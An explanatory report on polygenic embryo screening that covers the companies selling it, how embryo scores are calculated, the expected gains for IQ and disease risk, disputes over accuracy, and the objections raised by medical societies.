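# Polygenic embryo screening: a technology sold before it was governed

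## What is sold, by whom, and how an embryo is scored

Polygenic embryo screening is a genetic test that ranks embryos from in vitro fertilization (IVF) by predicted risk of common diseases such as diabetes and breast cancer. Some companies also rank them by predicted height, IQ or eye color. Professional documents call the test PGT-P, short for preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic risk. American companies have sold it since 2019, although medical societies advise against it. By May 2026 the companies said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*.

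Embryo screening takes place partway through IVF. The woman takes hormones for some weeks so that many eggs ripen at once, a doctor collects the eggs in a minor operation, and the clinic fertilizes them and grows the embryos for about five days. By then each embryo has an outer layer of cells that will become the placenta. An embryologist removes a few of these cells, often five to ten, and freezes the embryo while a laboratory reads the cells' DNA. The couple later receives a ranking of the embryos, in a report or on a website, and chooses which one to transfer to the womb.

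IVF costs about $15,000 in the United States and may yield as many as ten embryos, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Scott Alexander's July 2025 survey of the market on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Screening adds from about $3,000 to $50,000. Some buyers need IVF because of infertility, but NPR found that others go through it only to have embryos to screen.

### The older embryo tests

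Clinics have tested embryos for decades, mostly to answer simpler questions. One test, PGT-A (A for aneuploidy, a wrong number of chromosomes), counts an embryo's chromosomes. An embryo with a third copy of chromosome 21, for instance, has Down syndrome. Another test, PGT-M (M for monogenic), looks for a mutation in a single gene. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the example of sickle cell anemia, which comes from a specific mutation in the HBB gene. If each parent carries one copy of the mutation, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two copies and developing the disease, and PGT-M can show which embryos have two copies.

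No single gene determines who gets most common diseases. Type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia run in families, but thousands of DNA variants each shift the risk slightly, and upbringing, diet and luck also affect it. A polygenic result is therefore a probability somewhat above or below the average, and an embryo with a low-risk score can still grow into a person who develops the disease.

### From a few cells to a score

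Five or ten cells hold too little DNA for a sequencing machine, so technicians first break the cells open and make millions of copies of the DNA. Some stretches of the genome are copied many times and others hardly at all. Where an embryo has inherited two different versions of a variant, one of them can be missing from the copies.

The parents' DNA helps fill the gaps. A child inherits each chromosome from a parent in a few long blocks, so scattered readings from the embryo are usually enough to show which of the parent's two chromosomes each block came from. Software can then fill in the letters between those readings from the parent's genome, which a laboratory can read well from saliva or blood. Geneticists call this imputation. Herasight, which started selling in 2025, is the only company that does this for embryos, according to a reply under *The practical guide to superbabies*, a buyer's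 guide on the web forum LessWrong. The others use what they can read directly from the embryo. Genomic Prediction reads a selected set of variants, and Orchid reads the whole genome.

The rest of the score comes from other people's DNA. In a genome-wide association study, researchers take the DNA of many thousands of adults, along with their medical records or test results, and estimate for one variant at a time how the disease or trait changes with each extra copy. Chromosomes come in pairs, so everyone has zero, one or two copies of a given variant. For a measured trait such as height, the simplest version fits the line

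y = a + w × x + adjustments for age, sex and ancestry

where y is the trait, x is the number of copies and w is the variant's weight. UK Biobank, a research collection with genetic and health data from 500,000 volunteers, is a major source for these studies. Neighboring variants tend to travel together, so whoever builds the score has to correct the weights to avoid counting one effect several times.

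The polygenic score is then a sum over all the variants:

S = Σ (weight × number of copies of the variant)

In an invented example, a disease score uses three variants, A, B and C, with weights of +0.10, +0.05 and −0.08. C's weight is negative because the variant is protective. A couple has three embryos.

| Embryo | Copies of A | Copies of B | Copies of C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.00 = 0.25 |
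| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.16 = −0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.00 + 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 |

Embryo 2 has the lowest score and ranks first. The score alone is of no use to a parent, so the company combines it with the frequency of the disease in the population. Disease weights are usually on a log-odds scale. If a person with the average score of 0.07 has a 10% lifetime risk, or odds of 0.111, then an embryo with score S has odds of 0.111 × e^(S − 0.07). Converting the odds back to risks gives 11.7%, 9.3% and 9.6% for the three embryos. Real scores can add up more than a million variants, but the arithmetic is the same.

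Companies differ in how they present the results. Nucleus, a New York company, gives the chance of a condition, such as 5%, instead of a percentile, and leaves the choice of embryo to the couple, according to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025). Screening for many diseases produces many rankings of the embryos, which may disagree. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes scores for 17 diseases. Genomic Prediction combines its scores into one "embryo health score" and Herasight offers a longevity index, both of which weigh diseases by their effect on length or quality of life. Some parents combine the scores in their own spreadsheet. Any such total depends on a judgment, which genetics can't supply, about how bad one disease is compared with another.

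Errors can enter at every stage. Embryo 3 has one protective copy of C. If the other version drops out during copying, the laboratory will read two protective copies, the score will fall from 0.02 to −0.06, and embryo 3 will rank first instead of embryo 2. One misreading hardly matters in a score with a million variants, but imputation that assigns a long block to the wrong parental chromosome matters more because it changes many variants together.

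The weights are the larger worry. Each is an estimate with a margin of error, and most of the volunteers whose data produced them have European ancestry, so the scores predict less well for everyone else. Weights can also reflect differences between families, such as wealth, that correlate with certain variants. A score built on such weights may predict well among unrelated people but poorly among siblings, and a couple's embryos are siblings. A within-family test exposes this problem by checking whether the score predicts differences between siblings. In *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told Soufi that the company runs this test on adult siblings. The last step, converting the score to a risk, assumes that a disease will be about as common when today's embryos reach middle age as it is among the adults in the databases,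 which is harder to check.

### What each company was willing to score

The sum can be calculated for height as well as for heart disease, provided that a study has supplied the weights. Company policy partly determines what is left out of the reports, and these policies loosened over six years.

Genomic Prediction, a New Jersey company that sells its tests under the name LifeView, was the first to offer polygenic embryo screening, in 2019, and scored embryos only for health. The *Nature* reporter Max Kozlov described an advertisement in which a voice wonders whether a girl with her mother's eyes will also inherit her mother's breast cancer. The company's chief scientific officer, Nathan Treff, learned at 24 that he had type 1 diabetes and wanted to spare children the disease. WHYY's *Startup offers genetic testing that promises to predict healthiest embryo* profiled the first child born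 after this kind of selection, whose birth the company announced in 2021. Demand for more than health scores was already known, and Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the company, predicting that people would take an interest in a tool that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT.

Orchid, a Palo Alto company, entered the market in 2023 and also limited its screening to health. Its selling point was sequencing the embryo's whole genome, which can catch new mutations that neither parent carries, including some that cause autism or developmental disorders. The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies* describes Orchid's founder, Noor Siddiqui, presenting the technology to wealthy women at a dinner in Austin as a way to help eradicate disease.

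IQ rankings were already being sold privately by then. In late 2023 a reporter from HOPE not hate, a British group that campaigns against the far right, posed as an IVF patient and met several times with the people behind a product called PolygenX. HOPE not hate's *The Superbaby Factory*, published in October 2024, traced the product to the start-up Heliospect Genomics and its founder, Michael Christensen, a former day trader from Denmark. Tobias Wolfram, introduced as chief science officer, described IQ as "basically the starting point of the company."

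The staff told the reporter that a couple would go to an IVF clinic in a country with light regulation, such as the United States, ask for their embryos' genetic data and send it to PolygenX. They would get a login to a hidden website that ranked the embryos by IQ, sex, ADHD, bipolar disorder and several cancers, then return to the clinic and ask for the one they wanted. The staff quoted the reporter $50,000. The Guardian, which covered the undercover recordings at the same time, reported that this was the top price, for 100 embryos, and that more than a dozen couples had used the service. It also reported that managers claimed a gain of over six IQ points, a figure that depends heavily on the number of embryos and the quality of the score.

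Nucleus began selling trait selection to the public in June 2025. The company, which Kian Sadeghi founded in 2021, had previously tested adults. For $5,999 it now offered embryo predictions that included IQ, height, body mass index, hair and eye color, and left-handedness. In November 2025 it advertised in New York with the slogan "Have Your Best Baby," which it used again in 2026 in advertisements with IVF doctors. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, from November 2026, cites a company model that projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, from December 2026, reports that Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Most of those must be single-gene conditions, which a laboratory can detect without a polygenic score.

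Herasight launched within weeks of Nucleus, offering scores for disease and height and an IQ predictor for which it claimed an average gain of about six points with five embryos. It looks much like a public version of Heliospect. Futurism names Wolfram as one of the two geneticists who unveiled it, and Anomaly, the HOPE not hate reporter's first contact at PolygenX, speaks for it. PolygenX had planned to go public in 2025, the year Herasight did, and the headline price is again $50,000. But Anomaly dates Herasight's founding to 2023, when Heliospect was already operating, and shared staff don't establish that one company legally became the other. It is safer to say only that people who had sold IQ rankings privately at Heliospect were selling them openly at Herasight by the summer of 2025.

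### Taking the data elsewhere

Genomic Prediction never offered IQ or height scores, but its customers could get them through Nucleus. One company can read an embryo's DNA and another can use the resulting data file to score the embryo. Nucleus launched its embryo service in partnership with Genomic Prediction. A couple had Genomic Prediction test their embryos, received its health report, and forwarded the raw data to Nucleus. Nucleus then applied its own weights to the same variants and scored the traits that Genomic Prediction had declined to score.

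The prices reflect the same division of labor. Astral Codex Ten put the cost at $9,249 through Nucleus and $53,250 through Herasight. Without the companies' own fees of $5,999 and $50,000, each comes to $3,250, the amount Genomic Prediction charged for five embryos.

Genomic Prediction's restraint therefore applied to little beyond its own reports. The company bears some responsibility for how its customers' files were used, since it had agreed to the partnership, but refusing might not have achieved much. Herasight confirmed to The Guardian for *UK IVF couples use legal loophole to rank embryos* in December 2025 that it can work from the data of an ordinary PGT-A test, the chromosome count that clinics run routinely. A laboratory that has never sold a polygenic score can thus become a supplier to a company that ranks embryos by IQ. British clinics are not allowed to perform polygenic screening,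 but patients there have used data protection law to demand their embryos' raw data and have sent it to the United States. One woman with 16 embryos in storage was hoping for six with an excellent profile.

A laboratory can still withhold the data. A reply under *The practical guide to superbabies* mentions several people in Australia whose testing company won't release theirs, and recommends that Australian patients go abroad for the whole procedure.

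### Prices and scale in 2026

Prices vary widely for tests that start from the same few cells. The lowest is the $3,250 that Genomic Prediction charged for five embryos in 2025, and the highest is Herasight's $50,000 for any number of embryos. In 2026 Herasight added a cheaper health-only version without the IQ score, which commenters under the LessWrong guide put at about $20,000. One of them objected that leaving out IQ probably saves the company almost nothing, because it already has the embryo's data and only the weights differ. If that is right, the higher price is largely a charge for access to the IQ score rather than for the cost of producing it.

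Alexander has used Orchid's and Herasight's tests on his own embryos, and he concedes that his 2025 survey probably reflects Herasight's view of the market better than its rivals'. This is a reason for caution about his figures, though it matters more for his verdict on whose scores are best than for the prices he lists.

The companies told NPR in May 2026 that their screening had already helped to create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds. IVF accounts for 2 to 3% of American births, or tens of thousands of children a year, so even hundreds would be a very small share. The companies are seeking more customers. By March 2026 Nucleus had expanded to India, Saudi Arabia and Jordan, though it limits what it offers in India, where the law restricts embryo selection.

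## How much choosing among embryos can change

The benefit a couple gets for these prices depends on how many embryos they have, how widely the trait varies, and how well the score predicts differences among their own embryos. The fair comparison is between the child they would have by choosing an embryo on its score and the child they would have by picking one at random. Geneticists call the difference the gain.

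### The expected gain

An embryo's score is the average of its parents' scores plus a random part, which depends on which of each parent's two copies the embryo received at each place in the genome. Averaging two independent numbers halves their variance (the square of the standard deviation), so the average of two unrelated parents' scores has half the variance of scores in the population. Scores vary as much among children as among their parents' generation, so the random part must account for the other half. A couple's embryos share the parental average and differ only in the random part, so their scores have about half the variance of scores in the general population.

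Now take a trait with standard deviation σ, and a score that explains a share R² of its variance. The predicted values have variance σ²R² across the population and σ²R²/2 among one couple's embryos. The highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies on average k(n) standard deviations above the middle, so

gain ≈ k(n) × σ × √(R²/2)

The best embryo's score is expected to be k standard deviations above the batch average, where k is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. IQ has a standard deviation of 15. With ten embryos and a score that explains 5% of the variance, the expected gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 points. A score that explains 16% would give about 6.5 points.

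| Embryos | k(n) | IQ gain, R² = 0.05 | IQ gain, R² = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.4 | 7.9 |

The gain grows with the square root of the score's accuracy, so tripling the accuracy less than doubles the gain. Extra embryos soon add very little. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay on a genetics blog, estimates that choosing among ten embryos for educational attainment would add about ten months of schooling, and that adding another ten months would take 1,000 embryos.

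### Checking the formula on real families

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues derived essentially the same rule and tested it on simulated embryos. They took the genomes of 102 Ashkenazi Jewish couples and 919 young Greek men, paired people on a computer, and simulated offspring using the ordinary rules of inheritance. Their scores explained about 24% of the variance in height and 4% in IQ. With five embryos, a typical number for an IVF cycle, the average gain was about 2.5 cm or 2.5 IQ points. The matching numbers are a coincidence, as Carmi Lab notes in *Questions and answers on our paper*. Relative to how much people vary in each trait, the gain in height is more than twice as large.

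The same researchers also had height data and DNA from 28 large families, with an average of almost ten grown children each. They treated each family's siblings as a batch of embryos and picked the one with the highest genetic score for height. The average gain matched the theory, but results varied widely between families. Some would have gained up to 10 cm. The top scorer was the tallest child in only 7 of the 28 families, and in 5 families was shorter than the family average. Height is also the more favorable case, since the score for IQ was far weaker.

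Karavani and colleagues worked through an optimistic example for IQ, in which the score explains 15% of the variance and, together with the parents' own IQs, captures all the genetic influence on IQ. A child of average parents, chosen from ten embryos, would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125. Without selection, the range would be 73 to 127. The selected child would still have about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100.

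### Reading the companies' IQ figures

The 16% in the table is close to what Herasight reports for its own IQ score. Its researchers tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank whose data they had not used to build it. Across families, the score correlated at 0.41 with results on a 13-question reasoning test, an R² of 16.4%. Between siblings, the effect shrank to 0.355. This modest drop is good evidence that the score mostly reflects the child's own genes.

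The sibling figure, 0.355, is the right one for embryos. Squaring it gives an R² of 12.6%, and the formula then predicts a gain of 4.4 IQ points with five embryos. Herasight claims about six. Most of the difference comes from a correction for measurement error. The test takes only a few minutes and measures ability imprecisely, which makes any predictor look weaker than it is. After adjusting for this, the company puts the sibling effect at 0.456, which raises the predicted gain to 5.6 points.

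The correction is reasonable in principle, because selection would act on a child's ability, not on luck on the day of a test. But it raises the predicted gain by more than a quarter, and the size of the correction depends on an estimate of how noisy the test is. A second check, on 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine and ten, gave a corrected effect of 0.41, or about 5 points. Herasight keeps the weights secret, so outsiders can't repeat these checks.

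The Infinitesimal estimates that choosing among ten embryos can raise IQ by at most about six points. It bases this ceiling on a large sibling study, which found that common variants can explain at most 14% of IQ variance within families. Herasight's estimate for ten embryos is 5.8 points, just under the ceiling, but 7.4 after correcting for noise in the IQ tests. Much of the disagreement is therefore about this correction, which would also raise the ceiling if the tests in the sibling study were similarly noisy. According to The Infinitesimal, one person's scores on IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by about 8 points on average.

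Nucleus's much larger figure, 14.3 points, is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026). On average, the worst embryo is as far below the middle as the best is above it, so the gain over a random pick is half the gap, or about 7 points. Putting 7.15 back into the formula gives an R² of 19%, close to Herasight's corrected result. Komando also mentions an outside analysis that puts the advantage over an average embryo nearer 5 points, which would need an R² of only about 9%.

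The two meanings are easy to confuse. Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics*, a company profile on a jobs site, includes a September 2026 news item with a headline saying the model adds 14 IQ points. According to the item's text, Nucleus's white paper shows a smaller real-world gain.

### Why small shifts can halve a disease risk

A person either has a disease or doesn't, so the gain formula needs one more step. Geneticists usually use the liability-threshold model, which assumes that everyone has a hidden liability to the disease. This liability is the sum of all genetic and non-genetic influences, and it follows a bell curve. People whose liability exceeds a threshold become ill. If 1% of people get the disease, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average.

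Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, applied this model to embryos. Schizophrenia affects at most 1% of people, and the best score explained about 8% of the variance in liability. With five embryos, choosing the one with the lowest score lowers the child's expected liability by 1.16 × √0.04, or 0.23 standard deviations. Because most people with the disease are only just past the threshold, this small shift reduces the risk from 1% to about 0.48%, a relative risk reduction of 52%.

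The absolute reduction is about half a percentage point. A child's chance of never developing schizophrenia rises from 99% to 99.5%.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the professional body for US fertility specialists, makes the same point with type 1 diabetes. Because the prevalence is 0.34%, a 35% relative reduction lowers the risk by only 0.12 percentage points. About 840 couples would have to screen their embryos to prevent one case.

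Absolute reductions are larger where the starting risk is higher. For type 2 diabetes, which more than 20% of Americans develop, Lencz and colleagues calculated that choosing among five embryos would lower the risk by over 8 percentage points if the score were as accurate as common variants allow. In their model of a disease with 5% prevalence and one affected parent, selection lowered the child's risk from 10% to 5.8%.

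The benefit depends heavily on how the couple uses the ranking, and nearly all of it comes from choosing the lowest-scoring embryo. Doctors who use polygenic scores in adults look for the few people at very high risk, and a clinic could similarly exclude embryos in the top 2% and choose randomly among the rest. With today's scores, this would lower risk by less than 10% in relative terms, because most people who get a disease don't have an extreme score.

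Other estimates are lower. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study of nine diseases that found relative risk reductions of 15% to 35% for couples of European ancestry, even with ten embryos to choose from.

Crossing a diagnostic threshold can lower measured risk a lot while changing health very little. The Infinitesimal gives the example of severe obesity, defined as a body mass index (BMI) over 40. Choosing among ten embryos would lower BMI by about one point, yet the modeled relative risk falls by nearly 45%, because many people just above 40 end up just below it. Someone whose BMI drops from 41 to 40 has almost the same health problems as before. Cancer is different, since a person either has a tumor or doesn't. Schizophrenia may shade into milder conditions, so some of the 52% reduction could be less severe illness instead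 of no illness.

### Herasight and Nucleus on accuracy

Both companies say their scores are the best. Herasight claims that its scores are the best on the market at telling siblings apart, and that competitors differ dramatically in how well their scores work and how well they prove it. Its published sibling tests support the claim that its scores work within families, but don't by themselves show that a rival's scores are worse.

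Nucleus answered in October 2025 with Origin, a set of nine disease models. The company said in *Genomics Goes Public* (2025) that Origin beat all previous accuracy benchmarks, and that couples with five embryos could expect a risk reduction of more than 50% in common diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers. It released the models' weights so other researchers can test them. The supporting study, *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025), also tests scores both within and between families. Sadeghi of Nucleus and Treff of Genomic Prediction are among its co-authors.

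The threshold model gives a rough check on Nucleus's 50% claim. Capalbo and colleagues put the prevalence of type 2 diabetes at 10% and the share of variance in liability explained by an existing score at 9%. With five embryos, these figures give a relative risk reduction of about 39%. A reduction above 50% would require a score that explains about 16% of the variance, close to the 17% that Lencz and colleagues gave as the upper limit for common variants. Nucleus's claim is easier to believe for a rarer disease, or for one such as Alzheimer's in which a single variant has a large effect.

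Settling the dispute would require testing both companies' scores on the same siblings, none of whose data was used to build either score. Nucleus has made it possible to test its scores this way for nine diseases. Herasight has not done the same for IQ, the trait for which its claims draw the most attention.

### What shrinks the gain in a clinic

All these estimates assume that the chosen embryo will be born. Many aren't, so the n in the formula should be the number of embryos that would lead to a birth. If only three of five would, the expected IQ gain falls from 4.9 points to 3.6. If the top-ranked embryo fails to implant, the couple moves on to the second-best of the five, which has an expected gain of only 2.1 points. Parents who want two children face the same drop with the second child.

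Age makes this worse, because about 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the woman is 35, and 60% when she is 40. *Embryo selection*, an analysis based on 2016 prices and scores, put the expected gains for two groups of IVF patients at 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points after losses from abnormal embryos, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. Scores have improved a lot since then, but IVF still loses embryos at each of these steps.

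Some scores also predict much less well within families, where differences in wealth no longer help. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. That threefold drop in explained variance (R²) cuts the gain from choosing among embryos by about 40%. Scores for physical diseases usually lose much less.

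Ancestry affects how well nearly every score works. Herasight found that its IQ score kept 66% of its effect in African American children and 59% in East Asian American children, compared with children of European ancestry, though the East Asian American group had only 136 children. The gain from choosing among embryos shrinks in the same proportion. Capalbo and colleagues report that some scores lose more than 75% of their accuracy in African populations. They also note that when a couple has mixed ancestry, their embryos can inherit different proportions of each ancestry. If a score tends to run higher in one population for reasons unrelated to the disease, the ranking may sort these embryos by ancestry.

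Most buyers want to select for more than one trait, which reduces the gain in each. With equal weight on T unrelated traits, the gain in each falls to 1/√T of what it would be alone, so a couple selecting on four traits gets half as much in each. The total health benefit can still grow. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*, a Genomic Prediction study, tested a combined health index on 11,883 pairs of adult siblings. Choosing the sibling with the better index gave a median relative risk reduction of 20% across 11 diseases, according to Capalbo and colleagues. In a later study with a longer list of diseases, the median was about 8%. Astral Codex Ten reports Herasight's estimate that most people would gain one to four years of healthy life. When Alexander tried the company's index on a set of 20 embryos, the best one gained 1.66 years.

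Selection can also have side effects, because many variants influence several traits. Negative genetic correlations between diseases are uncommon and usually weak, around −0.1. Lencz and colleagues found that, with a correlation of that size, selecting against one disease raises the risk of the other by about 6% in relative terms. In a bad case, with a correlation of −0.3 and a prevalence of 1%, the increase was 22%.

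Karavani and colleagues warned that variants linked to higher IQ scores are also linked to autism and anorexia. Herasight looked for such effects in American children aged nine and ten and found that those with higher IQ scores had, if anything, slightly fewer autistic traits. This is reassuring about autistic traits in the general population, but it is weaker evidence about diagnosed autism. The children were also too young for a useful test of anorexia, which usually begins in adolescence.

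### A test on real embryos in Hunan

A study at a fertility hospital in Changsha, Hunan, China, shows what is left after some of these losses. In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, published in September, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) evaluated a breast cancer score with 263 variants. They first tried it on 184 women from families in which one sister had had breast cancer and another had not. In a random pairing of a patient and a healthy woman from this group, the patient would have the higher score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

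Women in the top 10% of scores had 4.07 times the odds of breast cancer that other women had. The paper gives two different 95% confidence intervals for this figure, 1.55 to 6.33 in the abstract and 1.73 to 9.56 in a table. The second fits the estimate better, since an odds ratio normally lies at the geometric mean of its interval's limits. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, whichever interval is correct.

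The team then scored 1,722 embryos from 310 past IVF cycles in which couples had tested for single-gene diseases. These were promising cases for selection because such couples often have several healthy embryos. Even so, only 55% of cycles in the hospital's wider group left three or more embryos suitable for transfer. The researchers simulated choosing the embryo with the lowest breast cancer score instead of the one that looked best under the microscope. This lowered the score by an average of 12 percentile points, or 10 when they also excluded embryos with abnormal chromosomes.

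Ten percentile points in the middle of the range is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The score's overall odds ratio was 1.40. If that is per standard deviation, as is usual, a ten-point drop would lower the odds of breast cancer by about 8%. Wang and colleagues don't claim any health benefit and say their results don't support routine use. The parents' own scores mattered more than the choice among embryos. When both parents were in the top fifth, 71% of their embryos were too, compared with 7% when at least one parent was in the bottom fifth.

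### What nobody has observed yet

The evidence so far comes from adults, from adult siblings used as stand-ins for embryos, and from simulations. Nobody has followed a group of selected children long enough to see whether they get fewer of the diseases their parents selected against. The first child born after polygenic selection is still in primary school or younger, and most heart attacks, cancers and cases of type 2 diabetes come decades later. Height and IQ could be measured sooner, but no family can compare its child with the children its other embryos would have become.

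Capalbo and colleagues consider a controlled trial impossible because it would take decades. By then the scores may be less accurate. Heart attacks may become easier to prevent, and variants that shorten lives today partly because they are associated with smoking will matter less in a generation that smokes less.

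## The dispute over whether it should be sold

People who argue about selling polygenic embryo screening often disagree about two separate questions. One is whether the test is good enough to sell now, which is mostly a matter of evidence. The other is whether parents should choose their children's traits at all, even with a test that works. The geneticist Ewan Birney (2019) objected on both grounds in *Why embryo selection for polygenic traits is wrong*. He called the science unfit for choosing embryos and also thought it wrong for a laboratory to start selling such scores without broad agreement from society. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, wants the United Kingdom to keep its ban because it thinks the scores are meaningless for embryos, and it says the ethics of embryo selection in general is not the main problem.

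### What the medical societies said

In December 2021, the European Society of Human Genetics called the test "premature at best" in *The use of polygenic risk scores in pre-implantation genetic testing* (Forzano, Antonova and colleagues, 2021). A score captures only part of the genetic risk and leaves out diet, exercise and surroundings. A couple usually has few embryos, and these differ from one another much less than strangers do, so the scores would rarely give a good reason to prefer one. Nobody had run a clinical study of the scores in embryos, and such a study would take decades. The society also wanted a public debate, before any use, about which traits people find acceptable to select.

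The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) backed this position and contrasted the test with single-gene testing, where a clinic excludes only the embryos that will probably develop a serious disease. Every embryo has a raised polygenic risk of something, so ESHRE argued that excluding those with high scores can't achieve much. It rated the clinical utility of the scores "low to non-existent."

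Some of these objections are weaker than they sound. Scores among a couple's embryos still vary about 70% as widely as scores among unrelated people. The companies offer to select the lowest-scoring embryo, which brings nearly all the benefit, though ESHRE is right that only excluding high-scoring embryos does little. The lack of any outcome data is a stronger objection.

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) concluded in its statement, *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection* (Grebe, Khushf and colleagues, 2023), that the practice had "moved too fast with too little evidence." It found the laboratory work fairly encouraging, since one study had shown a close match between embryos' scores and those of the same children after birth, but it wanted others to repeat the study. It was more doubtful about prediction. The score for coronary artery disease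 is one of the best available, yet over half of the people in its top tenth are never diagnosed with the disease, while 16% of those in the bottom tenth are. Nobody had shown that using the test leaves families better off.

ACMG also worried that buyers would misunderstand the tests. An embryo with a low polygenic score can still carry a rare single-gene variant that causes the same disease. Most IVF clinics don't employ certified genetic counselors and rely instead on the testing laboratories' counselors, who have a conflict of interest. Some patients may also assume that doctors have vetted any test a laboratory is allowed to sell.

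ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (December 2025) advises clinics not to offer the test and would allow it only in research approved by an institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects. ASRM feared that couples would reject embryos that could have given them a child, or repeat IVF in search of lower scores. It also warned that if parents transfer their best-scoring embryo first, the family may years later come to regard the younger children as the less healthy ones.

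ASRM's reference list includes two Genomic Prediction studies but none of the newer sibling tests from Herasight and Nucleus. Its doubts about accuracy therefore apply best to older scores, but the newer tests wouldn't have met its demand for evidence on safety and outcomes either.

Neither American society fully examined the ranking of embryos by IQ. ACMG looked at disease and explicitly set aside social, ethical and regulatory issues. ASRM said that nobody should use the test to select traits, but it also said the subject was outside reproductive medicine and declined to discuss it further. It therefore gives couples considering an IQ ranking very little argument for its clear "no".

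Fertility doctors are less united than their professional societies. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of U.S. reproductive medicine clinicians' attitudes on polygenic embryo screening*, questioned 152 specialists. Of these, 12% approved of the test, 46% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Most (58%) thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

### The sellers' reply

The companies' best argument is that polygenic scores can inform a choice IVF clinics already have to make. A couple with five healthy embryos has to transfer one of them first. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction* describes the default, which is to rank the embryos by their development and appearance under a microscope. Appearance may help predict implantation, but it isn't meant to predict a child's risk of diabetes. If the clinic is already taking cells for another test,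 a polygenic score adds information without a further procedure, and even a weak score should beat a random pick. Evidence from the children's own health would take decades to gather, too late for today's patients.

Polyakov, Amor and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection*, oppose clinical use but agree that screening adds no physical risk for a couple who are already having IVF and a biopsy for other reasons. They think the extra information can still do harm, and cite *Utility and First Clinical Application of Screening Embryos for Polygenic Disease Risk*, a 2019 report in which all five of a couple's embryos had a raised risk of breast cancer and the couple transferred none. Ranking embryos by polygenic score can also put another embryo ahead of the one most likely to implant. Couples can avoid this by using scores only to choose among embryos that look equally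 good, but that leaves fewer to choose from, which reduces the gain.

Genomic Prediction's researchers have answered the societies in two letters. The first was *Scientific refutation of ESHG statement on embryo selection* (Tellier, Treff and colleagues, 2022). According to ESHG's response, *Reply to Letter by Tellier et al* (Forzano, Antonova and colleagues, 2022), the researchers accused the society of citing unrepresentative papers and misstating the scientific consensus. They argued that sibling embryos differ enough to be ranked usefully and that the resulting fall in risk is comparable to that from single-gene testing. They added that about half of American IVF embryos already undergo some genetic screening.

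ESHG replied that five professional bodies had by then advised against clinical use, so any consensus was against it. It conceded that scores might identify a few outliers among sibling embryos, but denied that the usual differences between them would be large enough to matter. It also rejected the comparison with single-gene tests, and the reductions in risk support its position. Single-gene testing can take a child's risk of sickle cell anemia from 25% to almost nothing, while polygenic screening lowers the risk of schizophrenia by about half a percentage point.

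ESHG answered the point about existing screening by arguing that the popularity of one test doesn't justify another. It also cited a review that found too little evidence for routine PGT-A, which counts an embryo's chromosomes. Fertility clinics therefore already sell a test that falls short of the standard the societies want to apply to polygenic screening. That could be a reason to relax the standard for polygenic screening or to tighten it for PGT-A.

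The second letter, Widen, Lello and colleagues (2024), was a reply to ACMG. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2026), a review of 54 articles, quotes the letter's claim that peer-reviewed studies had "clearly demonstrated" clinical utility. The letter cited risk reductions of over 50% for several diseases, including 72% for type 1 diabetes in high-risk families. The 72% figure matches the top of the 45% to 72% range that Genomic Prediction had earlier reported from adult siblings. ASRM uses a figure of 35% for ordinary couples of European ancestry.

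The two sides disagree about what counts as proof. The company counts a fall in risk among adult siblings as evidence of utility. ACMG agrees that sibling studies are the strongest evidence available without a trial, but it wants to know whether real families end up better off. It points out that the environment changes and that parents may treat a selected child differently.

ACMG suggests that the difficulty of running a trial may be reason enough to reject the test. This standard is too strict because it would rule out any screening for diseases of old age, however accurate the scores became. Researchers could answer several other questions within a few years, such as whether embryos' scores match those of the children born from them, whether couples understand their reports, and whether screening lowers the chance of a birth. ACMG itself says that prospective trials could evaluate many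 aspects of the practice.

### Couples who do not need IVF

The argument that parents must choose an embryo anyway fails for fertile couples, who have no embryos until they decide to go through IVF. This group could become large. Cohn and colleagues cite a survey in which about a third of Americans said they would consider IVF specifically to use polygenic screening.

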